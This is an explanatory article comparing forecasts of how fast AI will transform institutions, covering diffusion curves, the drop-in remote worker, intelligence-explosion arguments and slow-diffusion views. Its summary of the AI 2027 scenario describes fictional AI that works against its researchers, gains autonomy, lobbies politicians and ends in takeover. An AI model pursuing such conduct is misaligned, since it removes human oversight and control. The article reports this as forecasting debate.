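# Hard take-off of AI-driven social and institutional change: the arguments, the evidence and the forecasts

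## What a hard take-off of social change means and how spread is measured

A hard take-off of social change is a transition in which new AI tools, and new ways of organising people around them, go from rare to normal within months. For example, most accountants or most tax offices would work one way in January and very differently by autumn. Electricity and the computer changed work and government at least as deeply, but over decades. Some people expect advanced AI to bring such change within months, while others expect it to take decades, as earlier technologies did. A third group expects it to take a few years, because they think a society can change no faster than the slowest step in the process, which may be retraining staff or amending a law.

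These people often talk past each other, partly because they use "take-off" for several different things.

### Take-off in the laboratory and take-off outside it

The term "take-off" first described machines. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff*, a reference entry on a forum that hosted much of the early debate, defines it as an AI system going from some threshold, often human level, to superintelligence. A hard take-off takes minutes, days or months, and a soft one takes years or decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three speeds in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom's fast take-off lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. These periods run from when a machine reaches roughly human-level general intelligence to when it far exceeds the combined intellect of humanity.

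Bostrom models the speed of a take-off as the rate of change in intelligence, which equals optimisation power (the effort going into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve). The ratio does not include users, offices or laws. As Matthew Barnett's catalogue *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020) highlights, institutions matter to Bostrom because governments would have time to react to a take-off over decades but not to one over hours.

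*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) measures take-off by economic output. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, calls a take-off slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, close to the recent pace, doubling takes about 23 years, so even a "slow" take-off would be the fastest economic growth on record. Christiano expects a slow take-off because he thinks somebody will build a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI first, and that version would already transform growth.

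A fast take-off would have few precedents. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* searched estimates of past world output for any doubling that did not follow an earlier doubling lasting up to four times as long. The Industrial Revolution did not meet this test. The search found one case between 4000 and 3000 BC and a probable one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of farming, where the records are sparse.

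The forum post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out a weakness in Christiano's test. AI can improve gradually and still fail the test for a slow take-off, because its share of the economy stays small until late. In an invented example, AI starts at 0.1% of output and quadruples its production every year, while the rest of the economy grows at 3%. Total growth is about 3% in the first year, then 4%, 7%, 19%, 58% and 142%. The first one-year doubling begins midway through the fifth year, and output rises by only two-thirds in the four years before that, short of the doubling a slow take-off requires. Christiano's definition therefore classes this as a fast take-off, even though AI production grew at a constant rate.

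The label "slow" can also mislead. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that people use it to mean "smooth", and that a smooth take-off may well finish at an earlier date because early AI systems help to build later ones. For example, people often count the economist Robin Hanson as a sceptic of hard take-off because he doubts that any single project will outrun the rest of the world, yet Barnett notes that Hanson has argued machine intelligence could make the economy double on a timescale of months.

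Output is also an imperfect measure of what people care about. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) observes that real GDP growth could in principle fall during full automation, and that even a hundredfold rise in world GDP would not show whether a particular technology, such as brain uploading, had arrived. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, the researcher Ajeya Cotra likewise prefers to define take-off by its effects on the outside world. She measures it by the pace of physical technology, but acknowledges world output as another measure, which is central to Tom Davidson's model of take-off speeds. Tobias Baumann, whom Barnett also covers, makes the proposal closest to social change. Baumann would track how quickly the share of economic activity due to autonomous AI systems rises, and would allow for measuring this in "political time", which adjusts for the rate of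 social change.

A capability take-off is a rapid rise in what AI systems can do, whether or not anyone outside the laboratory uses them, while a social take-off is a rapid change in what people and institutions do. Either can happen without the other. In the classic fast scenario that Cotra describes, AI systems that automate AI research become vastly superhuman within months, during which physical technology hardly improves. A developer might also keep such a system to itself for legal or strategic reasons. In both cases, institutions such as local hospitals would run as before, even though superhuman AI existed. Conversely, if progress at the leading laboratories stopped tomorrow, schools, insurers and courts could still change abruptly over the following year as they rebuilt their routines around existing models.

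Cotra suspects that many people who are relaxed about AI risk expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most valuable work as well as people) within a few years, but expect the real world to change very slowly after that. Part of this gap may come from how people define AGI. Cotra says those who expect it within a year or two are more likely to mean a milder version of it, which lengthens the time between AGI and any radical change.

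### From invention to everyday use

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish four steps in the path from AI capability to social change. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation is the development of products and applications that consumers and businesses can use. Adoption is the decision by a person, team or organisation to use one of them. Diffusion is the wider social process by which adoption spreads and deepens, including changes to jobs, organisations, laws and norms. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that these steps happen on different timescales and that each has its own limits on how fast it can go.

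Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* illustrate the stages with one example. A language model is the invention, a code editor built on it is the product, and individuals who use the editor to make simple apps are the early adopters. The adaptation that might follow is "extreme personalization" of software. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, gives an example in which somebody trains a new model, somebody turns it into a better legal research tool, and then somebody has to persuade law firms to take it up en masse. A firm that buys the tool has adopted it, but diffusion has gone much further if the firm then hires fewer junior lawyers and stops billing by the hour, and the courts change their filing rules because briefs take less work to write.

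Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, cut the same sequence at three points. (The report comes from the research organisation RAND, and language models drafted most of its prose under the researchers' direction.)

- Capability existence is the first time a system with a given ability exists, probably inside the company that built it.
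- Operational deployment comes when widely used products or workflows include that ability, before broad effects appear.
- The onset of societal transformation is the point at which AI begins to affect productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics measurably and at significant scale.

This division resolves some apparent disagreements. Sarma and colleagues note that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right, because they are forecasting different events. The gap between such events can vary. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming the same lag for AI, since developers can distribute software through the cloud almost at once, and ChatGPT had 100 million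 users within two months of its launch. They add that sufficiently capable AI might speed up its own deployment. The first two points concern how quickly a product reaches people, which is only part of what delayed the gains from electricity. We also can't tell whether a take-off is hard from the date when transformation begins, because that depends on how long the change takes once it has begun.

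How a developer releases a model determines who controls the step from capability to deployment. People can use a closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT, only through a service run by its developer or a licensed provider, so the developer can delay, restrict, reprice or withdraw it. An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama models, is one whose parameters, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download, run and modify. Open-weight models are not necessarily open-source, because the developer may keep the training data and code private. Once copies are in circulation, the developer cannot recall them, and a company or ministry can run the model on its own machines without asking the developer, although it still has to carry out the steps that follow deployment.

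### The S-shaped curve

Economists usually describe the spread of a technology with an S-shaped curve, a practice that comes largely from research on maize. In *Hybrid Corn*, the economist Zvi Griliches (1957) examined why some parts of the United States adopted hybrid seed much earlier and faster than others. He fitted the same type of curve to each state and crop-reporting district, which reduced the differences among them to three numbers: when adoption started (the origin), how steeply it rose (the slope) and where it levelled off (the ceiling). Adoption started late in some areas for commercial reasons. Breeders had to develop hybrids suited to an area, and seed producers had to find it worth entering, which depended on market density and the cost of innovation and marketing there. A follow-up article, Griliches (1960), describes the curve's shape as almost universal: adoption is slow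 at first, fastest near the midpoint, then slower again as it nears its final level. Combines, corn pickers and balers had spread in the same way.

The curve is the logistic function:

A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here A(t) is the share of potential users who have adopted by time t, K is the ceiling, t₀ is the midpoint, when adoption reaches half the ceiling, and r sets the steepness. The formula follows if the number of new adopters is proportional both to the number of people who already use the technology and to the number who could but do not yet. Adoption is therefore slow at first, because there are few users to copy, and slows again near the ceiling, because few potential users remain.

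If s is adoption as a fraction of the ceiling, the formula rearranges to s/(1 − s) = e^(r(t − t₀)), so the odds of adoption grow exponentially. The odds are 1 to 9 at 10% of the ceiling and 9 to 1 at 90%, which is 81 times as high. Adoption therefore takes ln(81)/r, or about 4.39/r, to go from 10% to 90%. While almost nobody has adopted, the number of users doubles every ln(2)/r, or about 0.69/r.

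| Time from 10% to 90% | r (per year) | Early doubling time | Fastest growth, at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 8.8 | 29 days | 18 percentage points a month |
| 1 year | 4.4 | 58 days | 9 points a month |
| 3 years | 1.5 | 5.7 months | 3 points a month |
| 10 years | 0.44 | 1.6 years | 0.9 points a month |
| 30 years | 0.15 | 4.7 years | 0.3 points a month |

The top row shows the hard take-off and the bottom row shows classic slow diffusion. In the top row, a tool goes from 5% to 95% in eight months, so a yearly survey could find it at 5% in one round and past 95% in the next. The earlier rise from 1% to 10% takes about another 100 days in the six-month case and another 16 years in the thirty-year case, so a technology can look stagnant for a long time before anybody notices that it is spreading.

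Fast early growth is also very weak evidence that a technology will spread widely. While adoption is low, logistic growth is almost indistinguishable from exponential growth, so a forecaster can estimate the growth rate, r, but hardly the ceiling, K. Two tools might both double their users every 29 days, even though one is on its way to 90% of office workers and the other is about to stall at 10%.

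### What the curve leaves out, and a test that puts it back

The logistic curve tracks the number of adopters, so someone who tried a chatbot once last month counts as much as someone who works with one all day. Measuring intensity of use, in hours a week or share of tasks, can easily reverse a ranking of professions by number of adopters. If 80% of one profession uses AI for 5% of their tasks, AI is used in 4% of the work, but if 20% of another uses it for half their tasks, the figure is 10%. The unit of counting also matters, since a firm of a thousand people may count as an adopter because one department uses AI.

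The adoption curve does not capture reorganisation. American factories were already on the curve for electricity during the decades they waited for productivity gains. Hall's (2003) review of diffusion research covers social and institutional causes as well as economic ones, but the curve combines them all into r and K. The curve also assumes that the technology stays the same as it spreads. Hybrid seed improved over the years, but an AI product may gain abilities every few months, and each gain can raise the ceiling and start a new curve on top of the old one.

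A usable test of a hard take-off therefore has two conditions. Most people who could use a new tool or structure must do so within about a year, and it must change how they work. On a logistic curve, going from 1% to half of the potential users in a year requires an early doubling time of 55 days, close to the one-year row of the table. "Could use" has to mean that the tool would be useful to them and is technically within reach. If it also meant that their employer and the law already allowed it, every such obstacle would shrink the group of potential users instead of slowing the measured spread. A tool that only three firms were allowed to use would then meet the first condition if all three adopted it overnight.

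The test applies to each field separately, since nursing may change in a year when the courts do not. It covers how institutions are organised as well as the software they use. If nearly every official in a ministry starts using a chatbot to polish memos, but the same people still sign the same files in the same order, the ministry meets the condition on adoption but not the one on change. A country's tax administration would meet both if, within a year, most of its tax offices gave the first assessment of returns to AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) and moved their assessors to appeals.

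## The case for transformation within months or a few years

Most people who expect a hard take-off of social change think it will come from AI that can do a whole job, which the chatbots of 2024 could not. They think such AI would spread faster than any earlier technology, because it could do much of the work of adoption itself and because anyone who waited would lose out to rivals. Others point to professionals who already use AI without asking their employers. Some of these arguments imply a transition within months, but one of the most careful implies a decade.

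### AI that removes its own barriers

In *From GPT-4 to AGI* (*Situational Awareness*, 2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compares GPT-4 to a clever new employee who arrived five minutes ago. The model might be able to do much of the job, but it has not read the company's documents or talked to the team. A human recruit is of little use on the first morning but quite useful a month later.

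Aschenbrenner thinks three improvements would do the same for AI. The model would take in a firm's records as a new colleague does, which he calls solving the "onboarding problem". It would work on one task for weeks, and it would operate a computer as people do, joining video calls and using the firm's own software. Working for weeks is the largest improvement of the three. If a person thinks at about 100 tokens (word fragments) a minute, the few hundred tokens that GPT-4 could use coherently amount to a few minutes of thought, and millions of tokens amount to months. The result would be a "drop-in remote worker" that could automate basically any job that can be done remotely. Aschenbrenner thought this plausible by the end of 2027.

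Aschenbrenner argues that social change could come abruptly because firms could adopt an AI remote worker more easily than a weaker model. To get value from a weaker model, a firm has to redesign its workflows and build software around it, which is slow and tedious. A remote worker needs much less of this because it can fill a role the firm already has for a person. If models improve faster than firms can reorganise, most firms will still be struggling with the weaker models when the remote worker arrives, and much of the economic value will then come at once, in what he calls a "sonic boom".

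This makes the argument hard to test in advance, since sceptics and believers in the sonic boom both expect firms to be slow with today's models. Sarma and colleagues suggest that settling it may require watching how systems far more capable than today's fare against real barriers.

In a stronger version of the argument, AI also does the integration. An agent that can read a firm's procedures and write software could presumably connect itself to the payroll system and teach the staff to use it. Aschenbrenner's essay does not spell this out, but he expects automated AI engineers to solve the remaining bottlenecks to automating everything. Sarma and colleagues give the argument that highly capable systems might adapt to each organisation, solve their own deployment problems and learn on the job. Tom Davidson's model of take-off speeds adds a feedback effect, in which even partial automation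 of mental work speeds up later adoption.

All of this assumes that the main barriers are tasks AI could do, but many of them are requirements to get permission. An AI system can draft an application to a medical regulator in a minute, but the regulator still has to approve it, and somebody has to accept liability if a patient dies. Aschenbrenner concedes that regulation or social choice could easily slow the spread of AI in medicine and law.

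A drop-in worker is also easy to adopt because the organisation does not have to change. Suppose an insurer gives forty clerical jobs to AI agents but keeps the same forms and approvals. This is a drastic change for the forty clerks, but the insurer works much as it did before. Redesigning the insurer around what agents do well would take longer, and the remote-worker argument gives less reason to expect that to happen quickly.

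### The comparison with hiring

In *Dario Amodei — “We are near the end of the exponential”* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why AI should be harder for firms to absorb than the new workers they take on all the time. An AI system can read a company's entire message history and shared files in minutes, and its copies can share what they learn. Hiring a person is risky because employers can't fully observe how good an applicant is, whereas a firm that has vetted one AI model can hire as many copies of it as it likes. Employers pay people more than $50 trillion a year in wages even though hiring them is difficult.

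Patel concluded from this that current AI must lack something that human workers have, because if it could do what people do, firms would find it easier to take on than people and would already be doing so quickly. Patel said that "diffusion is cope", meaning that people blame slow adoption when the model can't do the job.

Patel gave an example from his own business, where he had spent years building tools from language models for tasks that consist entirely of text, such as picking the best clips from a transcript. The models did perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job, but he could not help them improve over months as he could with an employee, so he still hired people. He doubted that AI would change the world hugely without this ability to learn on the job.

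The comparison therefore cuts both ways. It counts against anyone who thinks that AI as capable as a human worker already exists and that only institutional inertia hides it. But if developers do supply the missing ability, the same reasoning predicts that firms will take AI on at least as readily as they take on people. (Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, replied that adoption would be much faster than for any previous technology but not instant.)

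The weak point is the premise that AI would be easier to take on than a person. Hiring a person takes effort, but employment contracts, professional licences, references and disciplinary procedures already settle who may do what and who answers for mistakes. A firm that takes on AI agents has to work much of this out afresh. A flaw in a model is also repeated in every copy, so it can do more damage than one bad recruit, which gives a careful firm reason to start with a few copies. Firms also usually absorb newcomers a few at a time, among colleagues who know the routines, and a firm that replaced most of its workforce in a year would have few such colleagues left.

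### Rivals who punish delay

If one law firm uses AI to draft contracts at a tenth of the usual price, its competitors have to follow or lose clients. A defence ministry that expects its enemy to plan operations with AI has a similar reason to adopt it quickly. Sarma and colleagues list commercial and geopolitical competition among the main reasons to expect AI to spread rapidly. Amodei told Patel that many large companies were already shortcutting their usual purchasing process to get Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

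Competition can produce a hard take-off only if early adopters gain a lot, their rivals notice, and laggards suffer before they would have adopted anyway. How much laggards suffer depends on how fast everyone else is growing. If economies grow by 3% a year, a country that falls a year behind its rival has about 3% less output. If economies doubled every year, the same delay would leave it with half its rival's output. Competition can therefore sustain a rapid transition more easily than it can start one.

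History is also a reason not to give competition too much weight. Firms and states competed during earlier technological revolutions, and those technologies still took decades to transform economies. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whom Sarma and colleagues cite, argues that the countries that gained power from past revolutions were those with the institutions to spread a technology through their economies, whether or not they had pioneered it. If Ding is right, a country in a rivalry gains from spreading technology quickly, but the rivalry does not give it the institutions to do so.

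Many institutions have no competitors. Taxpayers can't switch to a faster tax office, and a family court keeps its cases however long the queue. Even fierce competition can favour caution, for example when a hospital would lose more from one fatal error than from waiting another year to adopt AI.

### Professionals who do not wait for approval

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (AI Futures Project, 2025) is psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander's reply, on behalf of a forecasting group, to Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow diffusion. He bases his argument on what people already do. Narayanan and Kapoor, both computer scientists, had examined about 50 uses of prediction in decisions about individuals, in areas such as criminal risk and insurance. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods, which they argued was largely because of concerns about safety.

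Alexander thinks these examples are misleading because an institution had to choose each tool. A hospital that wants software to predict sepsis holds meetings, pays a supplier, hires specialists to connect the software to its systems and trains its doctors. A doctor who wants a second opinion on a treatment plan can ask ChatGPT. Alexander does this regularly, and so do a growing number of his colleagues in the San Francisco Bay Area.

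His figures come mostly from surveys:

- 76% of doctors in one study used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.
- Among legal professionals, use of AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.
- 62% of programmers already used AI to help them code, and another 14% planned to do so soon.
- 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week.

He adds that Microsoft's chief executive said AI wrote 30% of the company's code, and he predicts that all of these numbers "are the lowest they will ever be".

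The most striking rise is among lawyers, from 19% to 79%, which multiplies the odds of adoption by 16. If adoption follows a logistic curve that ends with every lawyer using AI, going from 10% to 90% would take about 19 months. That is close to the pace of a hard take-off, provided the two surveys asked comparable people comparable questions.

Alexander also disputes that people hold back from using AI when the stakes are high. In April 2025 the US government announced tariffs whose formula made little economic sense but matched what four popular AI models recommended when asked how to calculate a tariff policy. The government denied having used AI. That July, after an update, the social network X's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler" and produced violent abuse for hours. X withdrew it briefly, and when it returned, millions of people went on asking it factual questions. Alexander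 concludes that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious adopters, while the most aggressive ones determine the pace of change.

He needs only some groups to be aggressive, chiefly the AI laboratories, the government (especially politicians and their staff) and the armed forces. The laboratories know how to use AI and face little regulation, so they can use each model to build the next. Very capable AI could then help them overcome other barriers, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. He accepts that there are more barriers in industry, especially where firms would have to build robots and refit factories.

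A commenter on the AI Futures Project blog objected that the question is how long AI agents will take to control real processes once suitable agents exist. The commenter still had to sign documents in pen and fax them, four decades after the people involved had started using email. Private use can spread quickly because it doesn't require institutions to change. A doctor who checks a plan with ChatGPT still sees patients in the same slots and sends the same bills, so Alexander's surveys are evidence about whether people adopt AI but reveal little about whether their institutions change.

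Narayanan and Kapoor also object that many users spend very little time with AI. Alexander replies that time is a poor measure of importance. The average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and an official could get a tariff schedule from a chatbot in one sitting. This is a good answer where a single decision has large effects, but a weaker one for a hospital or a ministry, which changes only when many people change what they do every day.

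### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse base their argument on AI's effect on research rather than on its adoption. They argue that AI will speed up research, which will speed up technology and industry, and that the new technologies will force institutions to make decisions faster than they can handle.

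They measure AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers it would take to make the same contribution. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The computing power available to run AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the efficiency of running models at a given level of ability grows about tenfold. Together these trends allow the number of AI "researchers" to grow 25-fold a year, an increase of 2,400%, or 600 times the human rate. As evidence on efficiency, they note that GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022 and that, less than three years later, a better model cost about $0.04.

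This makes little difference to total research effort while AI contributes a small share of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to match the whole human research effort within two decades, and perhaps well within one. After that, most of the growth in the total comes from AI. Suppose AI's contribution is by then growing more slowly, at fivefold a year. If humans and AI each contribute one unit at parity, a year later humans contribute 1.04 units and AI contributes 5. The total has roughly tripled in that year, whereas it previously grew by a few per cent a year.

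More effort does not produce proportionally more progress, so MacAskill and Moorhouse turn to a standard family of growth models, which usually take this form:

growth rate of technology = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here R is research effort, A is the current level of technology and c is a constant. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress, because some of them duplicate each other's work. If β is above 0, discoveries become harder as the easy ones run out. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for both effects and calculate that research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over ten years, nearly doubling every year, to fit a century of progress into a decade.

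Their conservative scenario goes far beyond this. It assumes that training runs stop growing once AI reaches parity and that AI does not accelerate its own improvement. Research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-millionfold in a decade, which is enough for more than 300 years of progress at current rates. In their aggressive scenario, AI accelerates its own improvement and effort grows 25-fold a year. They give this feedback loop roughly even odds.

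Experiments are the obvious difficulty, because drug trials take time however clever the researchers are, and laboratories need equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising the required growth in effort to 10,000-fold, which is still a thousandth of the growth in the conservative scenario. They also argue that rapid advances in fields such as mathematics and computational biology could raise the average rate of progress even if other fields stood still, and that researchers with almost unlimited thinking time would choose better experiments and learn more from existing data.

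These replies are only partly convincing. If progress in a field depends on a five-year trial, no amount of extra thinking will shorten the trial, so no fixed allowance settles the matter. A high average across fields may be enough for a century of technological progress, but social change depends on which fields advance. A hundred years of progress in pure mathematics would change a hospital much less than ten years of progress in medicine.

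#### The industrial explosion

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect rapid research to lead to an "industrial explosion". Until now, adding more machines has eventually brought diminishing gains because people still had to operate them. If AI could replace human guidance and robots could replace manual labor, factories could make the parts for more factories, and output could keep doubling without more workers. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that, at the rate manufacturers now build factories and robots, output could double every few years or even months. They take living things as evidence that it may eventually double in days or weeks.

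They describe today's general-purpose robots as about as dexterous as "an extremely drunk person", so much depends on better robotics. They expect better AI to solve the problem of controlling robots, and they expect mass production to lower costs as it did for solar panels, whose price per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976. The start would still be fairly gradual because people would have to build the first capable robots. Energy would not stop the process early, since capturing the sunlight that falls on less than 2% of the world's oceans or deserts would allow energy use to rise a hundredfold.

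#### What the speed would do to institutions

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate such a pace by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. The United States drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after starting the Manhattan Project. Thirty newly independent states write constitutions within a year. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

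Not everything would speed up. People would still think and learn at the same rate, and elections and parliamentary sessions would keep their usual dates. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest another comparison, in which technology advances at its historical pace but everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. In that time people would have to deal with "grand challenges", developments whose handling greatly affects the value of the future. These include new biological weapons, leaders who no longer need loyal soldiers or officials because AI does their work, and the question of whether AI systems have rights. Some decisions would be hard to reverse, and societies would have little time for the trial and error by which they normally learn.

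The argument that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade gives less support to a hard take-off of social change than it first seems to. That compression is a tenfold acceleration. If adoption sped up as much as invention, a change that used to take thirty years would take three, and only a change that used to take ten years or less would finish within one. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that institutions would speed up even that much, so they worry that institutions may fail to keep up with very rapid technological change.

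### How *AI 2027* pictures the change

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt at a timeline for such a transition. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses AI to speed up its own AI research. In late 2027 the story splits into one ending where the company slows down and another where it races on. The table follows the race ending.

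| Date | Inside OpenBrain | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Coding agents sometimes save hours or days of work | AI assistants can order food, but few people use them |
| Late 2026 | AI has made algorithmic research at least 50% faster | Junior programmers face a job market in turmoil, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington |
| January to June 2027 | AI takes over most research, until each month brings a year of algorithmic progress | OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself, which delays job losses |
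| July 2027 | The company announces that it has achieved AGI | It releases a cheap remote worker; firms almost stop hiring new programmers, and 10% of Americans consider an AI a close friend |
| October 2027 | Researchers suspect that their newest model is working against them | A leak causes a backlash, and Congress summons executives and officials |
| December 2027 | An even more capable model gains autonomy | Powerful politicians and military leaders consult it for hours a day |
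| 2028 | The AI makes most decisions in practice | The public gets access, many people lose their jobs, and factories produce a million robots a month by the end of the year |
| 2029 | The American and Chinese AI systems give way to a joint successor | People live on a generous basic income or go through the motions of working |

This ending finishes with an AI takeover in 2030.

In *AI 2027*, capability take-off comes first, and social take-off depends on it. Most of the early change takes place inside the AI company OpenBrain. AI research accelerates most visibly in the first half of 2027, but ordinary workplaces get nothing new from OpenBrain in those months. The AI remote worker that arrives in July mainly affects programmers, start-ups and people's private lives, at least at first. The whole economy changes in 2028, after superintelligence already exists.

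AI 2027 depends on politics as much as on technology. By July 2027 in the scenario, 60% of Americans disapprove of OpenBrain and 25% approve. Rival companies ask for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but the President sides with it because he fears losing to China. The White House responds to public anger with job training and unemployment insurance. After the leak, the government joins a committee to oversee the company, which votes 6 to 4 to keep using the suspect model. Later the AI itself lobbies politicians and helps them manage mass unemployment so well that people are happy to lose their jobs. If Congress or the courts stopped deployment at any of these points, the economic transformation of 2028 would not happen on schedule.

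In the scenario, the factories also depend on political decisions. In 2028 the United States and China set up special economic zones where AI acts as central planner and the government waives the usual rules. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and workers who have lost their jobs move there for very high pay. The AI directs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses as they convert existing factories to make robots, which then help build better factories. A co-author told Lawfare, a national-security publication, that both of the scenario's endings include this aggressive deployment into the military and the economy, with new factories built to beat China.

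Kokotajlo and colleagues infer from two precedents that an economy of robots under superintelligent management might double in about a year, and sooner if it could trade with the human economy. The first is that countries converted car factories to make planes and tanks during the Second World War. The second is that a modern car factory produces about its own weight in cars in under a year. The wartime case is good evidence that governments can redirect industry quickly in an emergency. The car factory is weaker evidence, because it doesn't produce another factory or the mines and power stations that supply it.

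Some institutions stay slow even in this story. The Pentagon's purchasing rules delay its use of AI in 2026, and in 2028 the American drug regulator handles new medicines at a speed that is unprecedented but "still excruciatingly slow". Change is rapid in the story largely because the most powerful people adopt AI early and then build new places where the old rules don't apply.

*AI 2027*'s dates are less certain than its calendar suggests. Its authors thought the capability gains of 2027 could plausibly come up to about five times slower or faster, so a year of progress might take five. In *Introducing AI 2027* (Astral Codex Ten), Alexander asks whether the team really expects things to move this fast and answers "Sort of no". Kokotajlo still considered 2027 the most likely year for an intelligence explosion, but his median had moved to 2028.

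Kokotajlo also describes a much more uneven outcome in *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (The Star, 2025). If people kept AI under control, he says, most lives in 2030 might still be largely the same, while robot factories in nearby special economic zones produced everything people needed. Industry in those zones would have gone through a hard take-off, but nearby towns might still have the same schools, courts and town halls.

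## The case for transformation over decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change most institutions about as slowly as electricity and the internet did. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, predicts that transformative economic and social effects will take decades. By "normal" they mean that AI will spread much as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and that institutions will shape its course. They don't mean that AI is unimportant, as some readers have concluded from the title. They call electricity a normal technology too, and they expect a growing share of human work to consist of keeping AI under control. They present their forecast as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it.

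They restated the argument in September 2025 in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. A long chain of causes connects a gain in AI capability to any effect on society, they write, and both benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, not when a laboratory develops it. They were therefore puzzled that interest in the essay rose after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users. They had never predicted that capabilities would stall, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough would be evidence for or against their view. This is consistent, but it means that news about what AI can do can hardly test their thesis, and the evidence has to come from the barriers themselves.

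### A limit at every stage

Narayanan and Kapoor think change meets obstacles at each step from invention to diffusion. In research, they worry that scientists herd around popular ideas, as when the field neglected neural networks for decades. But they say their case would hold "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up", in a passage the AI Futures Project quotes in its reply.

A model can score well on tests and still be hard to turn into a product. AI can pass the bar exam, but, as Narayanan remarks in his slides on the essay, lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. A product also has to be reliable, which means getting a task right nearly every time. Suppose an agent books a business trip in 20 steps and gets each step right 95% of the time. If any mistake spoils the trip, it will book only 36% of trips correctly. If it got each step right 99.9% of the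 time, it would book 98% correctly.

Early in 2026 Narayanan, Kapoor and Stephan Rabanser found that AI agents' reliability had stayed fairly flat while their capability rose quickly. They tentatively suggested that this explains why agents' economic effects had so far been only gradual (quoted in Duke AI Health, *AI Health Roundup*, 2026).

The gap might also close suddenly. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), a debate with Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra suggests that agents may lack only one or two key abilities, such as noticing and correcting their own mistakes. If the agent in the example corrected nine in ten of its errors, its success rate would rise from 36% to 90% with no other improvement. Narayanan concedes that the gap need not last, and claims only that a long delay is most likely.

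AI agents have certainly kept getting more capable. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system for about $900. Kapoor and colleagues complain in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (2026) that Google released neither the code nor the prompt, but they accept that agents can now work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

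Narayanan most emphasizes what AI has to learn through use. AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, could teach itself chess in hours by playing against itself because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let engineers test in more realistic conditions and so collect better data for improving the software. But this took over two decades because mistakes could kill people, so developers could expand each round of testing only a little. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similarly slow progress wherever AI has to learn from experiments on people, from drug testing to economic policy. They say societies probably won't, and shouldn't, let developers scale up such experiments quickly.

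Scott Alexander replies that a teenager learns to drive in a few months. On this view, the software was slow because it needed far more data than a person, and future AI may need less. This is a fair point about learning, but a developer also has to prove that the car is safe. About one person dies for every 100 million miles driven on American roads. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car does no worse, its developer needs about 300 million miles without a death, however quickly the car learned. A fleet of 10,000 cars could cover that distance in a year, but few regulators would allow that many unproven cars on the road.

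Narayanan told Cotra that the most convincing experiment against his view would be for an AI to develop a real-world skill mostly in the laboratory, such as driving, planning a wedding or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client.

Users take time to change their habits even when a better tool is available. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as evidence of slow diffusion. Yet they also report that use of thinking models rose dramatically with GPT-5, which chose the model automatically. The obstacle was partly that users had to pick the model from a menu, and OpenAI could change that for everyone at once. Changing a work practice, such as how nurses hand over a ward at the end of a shift, would take far longer.

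### The sepsis tool and air traffic control

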